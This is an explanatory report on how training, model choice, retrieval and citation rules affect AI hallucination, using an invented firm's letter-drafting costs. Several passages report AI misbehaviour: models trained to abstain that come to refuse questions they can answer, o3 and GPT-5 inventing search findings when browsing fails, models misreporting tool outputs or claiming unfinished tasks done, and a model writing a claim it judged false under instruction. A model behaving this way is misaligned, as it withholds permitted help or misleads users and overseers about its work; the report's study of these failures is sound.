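In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, varying the reward r for "I don't know" while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when 2c − 1 > r, where c is the probability that the answer is right, so the threshold for answering is c = (1 + r)/2.

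| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B declined | Qwen-3-4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so at the lowest reward there was never a reason to decline. At the highest reward, Granite answered no questions, although it had been right on 46.8% of them before training. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test had only about 100 questions, so Qwen's 41% could be from 32% to 51%.

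Gao and colleagues call this failure the "abstention trap" and trace it to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". Declining scores highest in these groups, and the model soon also declines questions it could have answered. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's reward and small batches of 64, the model came to decline every question. All rewards were then equal, so learning stopped.

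Their method, KARL, uses the group to judge whether the model can answer a question. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn +1 and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn −1. If none is right, "I don't know" earns +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training has two stages. In the first, only right answers are rewarded on half the training questions, which builds accuracy before the model can default to declining. The second stage uses the group-based reward for every question.

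On Natural Questions, KARL reduced Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% of all questions and raised right answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. On biomedical questions, which were not part of the training, wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose slightly. Both training stages were necessary. Without the second, 31.4% of answers to Natural Questions were wrong. When the first stage rewarded only right answers on every question, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and did not resume in the second stage, because there were no such answers to reward.

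Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL strikes a better balance than TruthRL's reward, but whether it does depends on how much harm a wrong answer causes. With TruthRL's reward, Llama got 34.9% of Natural Questions right and 11.5% wrong. KARL added 7.8 points of right answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones, so KARL is better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen2.5-7B the break-even point is about 0.75. The invented firm, with its penalty of 39, would be better off with the more cautious TruthRL version of either model.

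Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of the collapse. Let p be the model's probability of answering rather than declining. Each training step changes the tendency to answer in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (expected score for answering + pull back towards the original model)

The KL penalty, which ought to stop a model from drifting into constant refusal, weakens as the model declines more often. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers, multiplies both the penalty and reward terms. It falls from 0.25 when p is one half to about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand. By the time the model declines almost everything, the penalty and the reward that would teach it to answer again are therefore both about 250 times weaker.

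The model gets that far only if answering everything loses points on average. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have 20%, and the penalty for an error is 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. If the model could adjust its response to each question separately, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the rest. But the questions share much of the machinery that decides whether to answer, so the large losses on hard questions also teach the model to decline easy ones. As it declines more, the average reward climbs from −1.5 towards 0, which looks like progress to a developer watching the training curve.

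Jha and colleagues' results fit this account. Granite's original accuracy of 46.8% was below the threshold in the two runs where it declined 78% and 100% of the questions. In the other six runs, the model's accuracy was above the threshold, and none collapsed. Accuracy below the threshold is also common on difficult questions. Che and colleagues point out that nearly all the leading models in the original AA-Omniscience test gave more wrong answers than right ones.

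They reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it still had the knowledge. All three runs gave the same result. The collapse did not happen in a control version that removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered.

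Another flaw in GRPO can make a model answer too often. Suppose seven of the eight answers in a group are "I don't know", with a reward of 0, and the eighth is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once most answers are "I don't know", every penalty works like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A developer who aimed for a 90% threshold could end up with a model that answers when it is 60% sure.

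Che and colleagues propose removing the decision to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and once the model is in use, the software withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. During training, each report scores 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the highest average score when c equals q, the true chance that its answer is right.

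By itself, this score would also reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score a perfect 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward of 2 points for right answers, and show that any reward above 1 point removes this incentive.

With this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 94% accuracy in a single run and answered 98% of the questions. These experiments used short questions and one family of models. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state and have not shown that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

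Che and colleagues' theory must also explain why TruthRL succeeded. They note that TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so the flaw in GRPO has no effect, and that its training questions may have been easy enough to avoid the collapse. The second point is plausible for questions that came with documents. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' untrained models gave more wrong answers than right ones on average, so easy questions may not be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that details such as batch size also matter.

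Some models have the opposite problem and decline too rarely to learn from it. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward, and the model Jha and colleagues trained never declined. They then tried fine-tuning Granite first, on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version declined to answer 39% of the problems. It got fewer wrong than the model that never declined (26% rather than 34%), but also far fewer right (35% rather than 66%).

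### When preferences reward style

Developers often train models on judgments of which answer is better, made by people or by another model standing in for them. A judge who can't check the facts has to rely on other qualities, and may prefer a definite date to "some time in autumn". Training would then make the model sound more confident without making it right more often.

Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for overall quality. The training raised the share of false claims in the model's long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10, because the judge gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. The experiment did not separate a confident tone from other features of style, so it supports the concern only indirectly.

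Preference training can reduce hallucination or increase it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced falsehoods such as common misconceptions. Wei and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained with human feedback. Without documents, the trained version answered more questions wrongly than the original (57.8% against 53.1%), but with documents it answered fewer wrongly (49.6% against 54.1%).

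A developer can also choose the pairs by factual accuracy. When Chen and colleagues did this, false claims in long answers fell to 53.4%, a much smaller improvement than the binary reward produced. They attribute the smaller improvement to the pairs being fixed in advance, because even the preferred answers contain errors and the pairs do not change as the model does.

### Stating the threshold in the question

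Training with a fixed penalty for errors gives a model one confidence threshold for answering in every use, although a wrong date in a pub quiz does much less harm than one in a contract. Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state its own scoring, for instance that an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when it is unsure and the penalty is high.

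The 2026 article tested this on four leading commercial models with 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, which would give a developer a reason to leave it out. It raised every score when the questions stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

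The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to train a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt gives. Earlier researchers had trained a separate model for each penalty. The method largely preserved the model's general abilities, and it needs no separate system to decide when to answer.

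Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A deployer can add one to the instructions its software sends with each request. The deployer can also check whether a model follows the threshold by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

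## Choosing and adapting a released model

Most deployers use a model as its developer delivers it. They choose the model and its effort setting, which controls how much reasoning it does before answering. Some developers also let them fine-tune the model on their own material. The choice of model affects errors a good deal, because the leading models of late 2026 behave very differently on questions they cannot answer correctly.

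### Models that know a lot and still guess

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, the leading model gave more than six right answers for each wrong one.

The table compares three successive leaders in accuracy with a more cautious model. The hallucination rate is again a share of the questions a model did not get right.

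| Model and effort setting | Date (2026) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | spring | 57% | 37% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | September | 67% | 24% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | December | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | December | two-thirds at most | under 4% | 4% |

In the spring, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, because it guessed so often. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 similarly came first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. The December figures come from a harder set of questions, so Fable 5.2's improvement on the earlier models is probably larger than it looks.

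OpenAI's models changed most in how often they guessed. At maximum effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy did not fall as a result. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had changed the questions by then, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

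Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, guessed wrongly on only about 4% of the questions they did not get right. Argon also got fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. In Artificial Analysis' ranking, Fable 5.2 at three different settings holds the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Argon's score cannot be higher than that:

right − 0.04 × (100 − right) ≤ 64

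This puts Argon's accuracy at about 65% or less, so it left at least a third of the questions without a full answer, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

A model with little factual knowledge can easily achieve a low hallucination rate. In September, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis measured was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### What more effort buys

Raising Fable 5.2's effort setting from high to maximum increased its right answers from 77% to 79% and reduced its wrong ones from about 13% to 12%. The effect on other models was less favourable. GPT-6 Astra's net score in September was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort, whereas Artificial Analysis had reported 11% at high effort in October. A model that works longer on a question may find a plausible answer more often.

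Running a model at higher effort also costs more. In Artificial Analysis' general test of ability, an average task at maximum effort cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1. Developers tend to advertise results from the best setting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives each model's highest score at any effort, so a deployer who plans to use a cheaper setting has to test it.

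### An uneven step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

Developers publish test results for each new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error. A firm that loses more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one would have done better with the older model on these questions.

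Mythos 5.1 did improve at accurately reporting the material it was given. In Anthropic's audit, one model steered each Claude model through about 4,100 simulated sessions and another scored the Claude model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 made up or misrepresented the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models. It also made fewer false claims to have finished a task. For the invented firm, whose model drafts letters from a contract, accurate reporting matters more than recall. Because the sessions were simulated, and many were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the scores are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often a letter will misstate a contract.

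On a third test, MASK, Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own stated view when a user or the deployer's standing instructions push it to. For instance, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked when the instructions called for it. Its reasoning labelled the claim false but treated the request as low in harm. Deployers write these standing instructions, so they should check that none of them pushes the model towards a claim that may be untrue.

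A company that deploys Fable 5.1 may also get answers from a different model. When a conversation triggers Fable 5.1's safeguards on cybersecurity, biology or AI research, the software can pass it to an older Claude model. A company in one of these fields should test the whole service with the safeguards switched on.

Scores from different testers are hard to compare, even for one model. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a net score of 43, which is 14 points below Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used only the public questions, but these are probably not much easier than the private ones. Artificial Analysis later compared the two sets across 86 models, using the revised test, and found an average difference of 0.2 points. Differences in settings or grading may explain more of the gap.

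### OpenAI's error rates from GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI has reported fewer factual errors with most new models, but it changed the test along the way.

| Models compared | Conversations tested | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | 7.3%, 8.8%, 5.8% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | conversations that users had flagged for errors | 3% less often with GPT-5.5 |
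| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | conversations that users had flagged for errors | slightly fewer errors with Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | conversations that users had flagged for errors | substantially fewer errors with Astra |

The figures in the first row come from Aigazine's account of the GPT-5.2 system card. OpenAI had an AI model with web access grade the answers. Counted by claim, the error rates were only 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relies on Mashable's reporting, gives much higher rates for the same three models (16.8%, 12.7% and 10.9%), apparently because the models had no web access. All these figures are second-hand, but GPT-5.2 has a lower error rate than GPT-5 in both sets.

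A model can become more accurate without producing many more error-free answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Suppose one model makes 10 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, while another makes 13 and gets 4% wrong. If the errors are independent, about 40% of the first model's answers contain an error and about 41% of the second's. A deployer who wants fewer letters with errors could therefore ask for shorter ones.

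OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a second measure, how often a model repeats the specific error a user had flagged. Sol did this significantly less often than GPT-5.5, although it made only slightly fewer errors overall. Larger GPT-5.6 models also tended to make fewer errors than smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra improved on both measures, most of all at very low reasoning settings. This helps deployers who cannot use high reasoning effort on every request.

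Flagged conversations are unusually error-prone, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in normal use. The results may also overstate how much new models have improved. Users flagged these conversations because an earlier model had made a mistake in them, and a new model with the same overall error rate would make some of its mistakes in other conversations. The results are good evidence that known errors are becoming rarer, but weaker evidence about errors in general.

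OpenAI also tested whether Astra reports that a tool it needs is missing, which matters when software is supposed to supply the facts. It gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. A deployer can run a similar test by withholding the contract and checking whether the model still writes a notice period.

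The best-known figure from the launch probably does not measure factual errors. OpenAI's announcement listed an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. It placed this among the alignment results and wrote that Astra was three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities, which matches the ratio between the two scores. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed Astra's figure to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. OpenAI attributed its revisions to corrections and normal variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The figure does not help a deployer estimate errors in letters.

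### When fine-tuning helps and when it harms

Fine-tuning on an organisation's own material is best suited to teaching form. A model can learn from a firm's past letters how to lay out a letter, what tone to use and in what order to deal with a client's questions, without needing to learn new facts.

Fine-tuning is a risky way to teach a model new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-M, a Google model, on short factual questions. They first asked the model each question repeatedly and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. Then they varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Stopping the training early avoided most of this drop in accuracy,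 as did replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know".

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun et al., 2025) helps to explain the damage by showing that a new fact can leak into unrelated answers. After training on an invented text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also named vermilion as the colour of other things. Rewording the training texts or discarding the largest changes to the model reduced this leakage by at least half, and the model still learned the fact.

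The invented firm could easily end up training its model to guess. Suppose it fine-tunes on 5,000 pairs of client requests and finished letters. The letters state notice periods that staff looked up in the contracts, but the requests do not contain them, so the model learns to state a notice period without seeing its source. If the firm adds the contract to each request, the model can learn to copy the period from it. The firm should also include some requests where the contract is missing or does not give a notice period, and pair them with letters that leave the period blank. If it placed the blanks at random, the model might decline too often, as Jha and colleagues' model did.

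Contract terms themselves do not belong in the training data, because they change and there is no reliable way to remove the old ones from a trained model. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2024) compared further training on a set of texts with giving the model relevant passages when it answered. Providing passages worked better, both for facts covered in pretraining and for new ones.

A fine-tuned model also becomes outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a firm that fine-tuned GPT-5.5 at its release would have been two releases behind in less than five months. Before fine-tuning, the firm should test whether clear instructions and a few sample letters in the prompt give the same result. If it does fine-tune, it should compare the model's right, wrong and declined answers before and after training, including on kinds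 of request that were not in the training data.

### Choosing between more answers and fewer errors

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. Per 100 questions in AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers and leaves 9 questions without a full answer, while Gemini 4 Argon gives at most 4 wrong answers and leaves at least 33 without a full answer. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer is less than about twice as harmful as a missing one. Argon is better if a wrong answer is more than about 11 times as harmful, however few questions Argon gets right. Between these limits, the choice depends on Argon's exact accuracy.

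In the invented firm, a false letter costs £200, 40 times the £5 cost of filling a gap. At that ratio, even a model that declined every question would beat Fable 5.2 on this test. The firm should therefore not let either model write letters from memory, and should compare models on its own requests with the contracts supplied.

The firm can borrow a method from OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The firm gives 1,600 past requests to two candidate models and has its labellers check the drafts. The first model, which answers more readily, produces 112 false letters (7%) and leaves a gap in 32 (2%). The second produces 80 false letters (5%) and leaves a gap in 160 (10%). The table shows what these errors and gaps would cost over 10,000 letters, and what they would cost if the firm used the same models for internal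 notes of routine calls, where an error costs only £10 to put right. The table assumes that each model performs as well on the notes as on the letters and that staff fill every gap correctly.

| Cost of a wrong output | Model that answers more | Model that abstains more |
|---|---|---|
| £200 (client letters) | 700 × £200 + 200 × £5 = £141,000 | 500 × £200 + 1,000 × £5 = £105,000 |
| £10 (internal notes) | 700 × £10 + 200 × £5 = £8,000 | 500 × £10 + 1,000 × £5 = £10,000 |

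The second model makes 200 fewer errors but leaves 800 more gaps, which cost £4,000 to fill. It is worth using when an error costs more than £20 (£4,000 / 200).

The firm should also allow for chance. With 1,600 drafts from each model, the 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Even at the lower end, the second model would avoid about 40 false letters a month, saving £8,000, twice the cost of the extra gaps. The firm chooses it for client letters and uses the first model for internal notes. Its letter drafts now contain about 500 material errors a month instead of 800, but that is still five times the limit of 100 it set.

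## Rules that limit what the model can write

Even with the better model, the invented firm gets about 500 false drafts a month. It can reduce that number by having its software restrict what goes into a letter. The restriction can be loose, such as an instruction to the model to keep to the contract, or strict, such as having the software copy the notice period from a database so that the model never writes it. Stricter rules give firmer guarantees, but about narrower matters, such as the form of a number or whether a quotation exists.

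### Instructions

Most deployers start with an instruction that the software adds to every request. The firm's instruction might read: "Use only the attached contract. If it does not state the notice period, write 'not stated'." An instruction makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but rules none out. OpenAI trains its models to put a deployer's instructions above a user's, yet its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the faster of the two main GPT-5 models had become worse at this.

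Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured the effect of a cautionary instruction on hallucination. They wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and had physicians check them. Six models answered each case under three conditions: normal settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and a temperature of 0. This gave 5,400 answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

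The cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, went from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token, made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because once a false detail is in the input, the most probable continuation often treats it as true.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, then ran the test on GPT-5. Without the cautionary prompt, GPT-5 adopted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. With the prompt, it did so in only 7.67%, following the prompt far more reliably than GPT-4o had.

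Every case in both experiments contains a false detail, so their rates do not apply to ordinary cases. The experiments also cannot detect the opposite mistake, in which the prompt makes a model doubt a rare but real test. But false details also appear in everyday requests. A client may write "I know I have to give 30 days' notice" when the contract says otherwise, and the model may repeat the error even with the contract attached.

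### Grounding by retrieval

When the document needed for a request is not known in advance, the software has to search for it. Searching a collection and giving the results to the model is usually called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a tutorial that draws on work in financial services, gives typical settings for each step.

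The software first builds an index. It cuts the documents into chunks of 500 to 1,000 characters. Neighbouring chunks share 100 characters, so a short sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers (1,536 in one common version). Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

When a request arrives, the software turns it into a list of the same kind and looks for the closest chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

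similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists drawn as arrows. With only two numbers per list, a request at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 with a chunk about notice periods at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with a chunk about parking at (0.6, −0.8).

The software keeps perhaps the five closest chunks, if they score at least 0.7. A second model can then rank them again by reading the request and each chunk together, which is slower but more precise. The software then gives the language model the request, the chunks and an instruction to answer from the chunks.

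If no chunk scores high enough, the system in the tutorial tells the user that it found nothing relevant and refers them to a person. The software enforces this rule even when the model would otherwise generate an answer. The tutorial recommends a minimum score of 0.75 for general policy questions, 0.80 for product questions and 0.85 for regulatory questions. A deployer can find suitable thresholds by testing values from 0.5 to 0.95 on 500 to 1,000 questions with expert answers. With a higher threshold, the system turns away more questions that it could have answered from the documents.

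Similarity scores measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so they can't reliably pick out the right contract. The firm's old and new contracts with a client may differ only in the notice period, and the search would score them almost equally. The software should filter the collection by client and date before it compares meanings. Even then, grounding guarantees only that certain passages are in the model's input. The model can still misread them or answer from what it learned in training.

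### What web search did for GPT-5

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with and without web search, which shows how much retrieval adds to a model that has already learned many facts in training. It used prompts from two public tests. LongFact has prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific subjects such as people and places, and FActScore has prompts for biographies. OpenAI then had its earlier model o3 list the claims in each answer and use a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the results for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering.

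| Hallucination rate, as a share of claims | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, specific subjects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed about a third of the errors on broad concepts but nearly three-quarters of those in biographies, where the model's memory was weakest. The effect is larger on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for their difficulty. Without search, GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy reached 95.1% with search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

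A better model can matter more than search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reports that on LongFact's specific subjects, o3 made errors in 5.1% of claims even with search, while GPT-5 made errors in 1.4% without it. Citations are an exception. The same article reports that GPT-5 still got 39% of them wrong without internet access, but that was half as many as GPT-4o.

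The benchmark rates are lower than those in ordinary use. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with search available, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5's claims and at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. The figures for o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. The grading model's verdicts matched those of human checkers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the model tended to detect more real errors than the humans. The later figures for GPT-5 in the previous section (1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses) show how much these rates depend on the prompts and the grading.

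Search can also fail. When OpenAI made the browsing tool return errors, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, for instance by inventing what it had found. GPT-5 did so 11% of the time, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, still did so 9.1% of the time. A deployer can avoid this by having the software stop when a search fails, before the model writes anything.

Requiring a model to search the web slows its answers. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a hospital monitoring system, cites another medical system that had to check its content on the web. The requirement reduced that system's hallucination rate from roughly 10% to 3% but made answers take three to five times as long. A letter can take a minute instead of 15 seconds without inconveniencing anyone, but the same delay could rule out the method for a bedside alarm.

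### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford ran the best-known test of grounding in professional work. They publicly registered their 202 legal questions before the evaluation so that they could not choose questions according to the results. Eighty were general research questions (including some from bar exams), 70 concerned a particular court or period, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 rested on a false premise.

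Between March and May 2024, the researchers asked the questions of three tools that search legal publishers' own libraries, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no sources for its main claims. Another grader, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them (kappa = 0.77).

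The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but a lawyer who got a complete answer was much more likely to be misled by Practical Law than by Lexis+ AI. Practical Law's collection held only practice articles by the publisher's own lawyers, not judgments or statutes. This narrow collection led the tool to refuse many questions but didn't make its remaining answers reliable.

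Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more chances to include an error. Magesh and colleagues point out that long answers also take longer to check.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Publishers have since changed their tools and the models behind them, so the percentages are out of date. The errors are still instructive, because they come from steps that every retrieval system has to perform.

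### Where grounded answers go wrong

A search can return the wrong document when the right one does not exist. When the Stanford researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The case probably matched because its text mentions a plaintiff named William Luther and uses the word "judge" nine times. A similarity search always has a closest match, and a minimum score excludes a bad match only if that match scores below it.

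The document may also be out of date. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California case that allowed certain car searches without a warrant, as good law. It supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled *Arturo D.* A judgment's text does not change when a later court overrules it, so the system needs a separate record of which cases still stand. Westlaw has such a record, but its tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as overruled but kept the claims that rested on them, which would leave the claims that most needed checking without a citation.

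The model may misread a document even when it is current and relevant. Westlaw's tool wrote that the US Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States* that collateral counts as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the court had decided the opposite. In another case, the tool presented the defendant's announced policy as the court's ruling. Judgments and contracts often state positions that they then reject or qualify, and cutting a document into chunks makes such errors more likely. If clause 12 of a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and clause 31 doubles it after the first year, the search may return only clause 12.

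All these answers could link to real documents. Magesh and colleagues accept that the promise of "hallucination-free" citations may be true in the narrow sense that the links work. But a tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation.

### Compulsory citation and quotation

A deployer can require the model to cite a source for every factual claim. If the software lets the model cite only the documents it was given, every citation will lead to a real document. The claim may still be false, but the reader will know where to check it.

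Fan and colleagues tested how well models answer questions when they must cite sources. Their benchmark starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from the Stanford study. Another model asks follow-up questions, and an instruction in every round requires in-text citations. Except on programming questions, an automatic judge extracts the claims, finds the cited sources and reads them in full where necessary, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it.

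Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest error rate, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Even with search, models still cited real sources for claims the sources do not contain. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the test's designers wanted questions whose answers do not change.

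The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with the human verdict 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The true rates could therefore differ noticeably from 30% and 60%, though probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Fan and colleagues also report a rate of about 30% for GPT-5.2 with search, whereas OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1% for the same model on five kinds of prompt, including legal and financial ones. Much of the gap comes from what each test measures. OpenAI looked for factual errors in answers to prompts like those of ordinary ChatGPT users. Fan and colleagues chose obscure subjects and counted a true claim as a failure if the cited source did not support it. As The Decoder's *New benchmark shows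 AI models still hallucinate far too often* explains, a little knowledge of an obscure subject is enough to make a model answer, but not enough to make the answer correct. The 30% figure is more relevant to a deployer whose readers rely on the citations.

Models also made more errors later in a conversation because they built on their earlier mistakes. The invented firm can limit this by starting a new conversation for each letter and including a fresh copy of the contract.

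Requiring an exact quotation is stricter than requiring a citation, because software can search the source for the quoted words. Software can also prevent misquotation by letting the model write only words that continue a passage in the source. The quoted words are then certain to be in the source, but they may not support the claim. In the contract with the two clauses, the model could quote "30 days' notice" exactly and still misinform a client who is in the second year. The automatic checks that run on the finished text compare the meaning of a claim with its source.

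### Restricted formats

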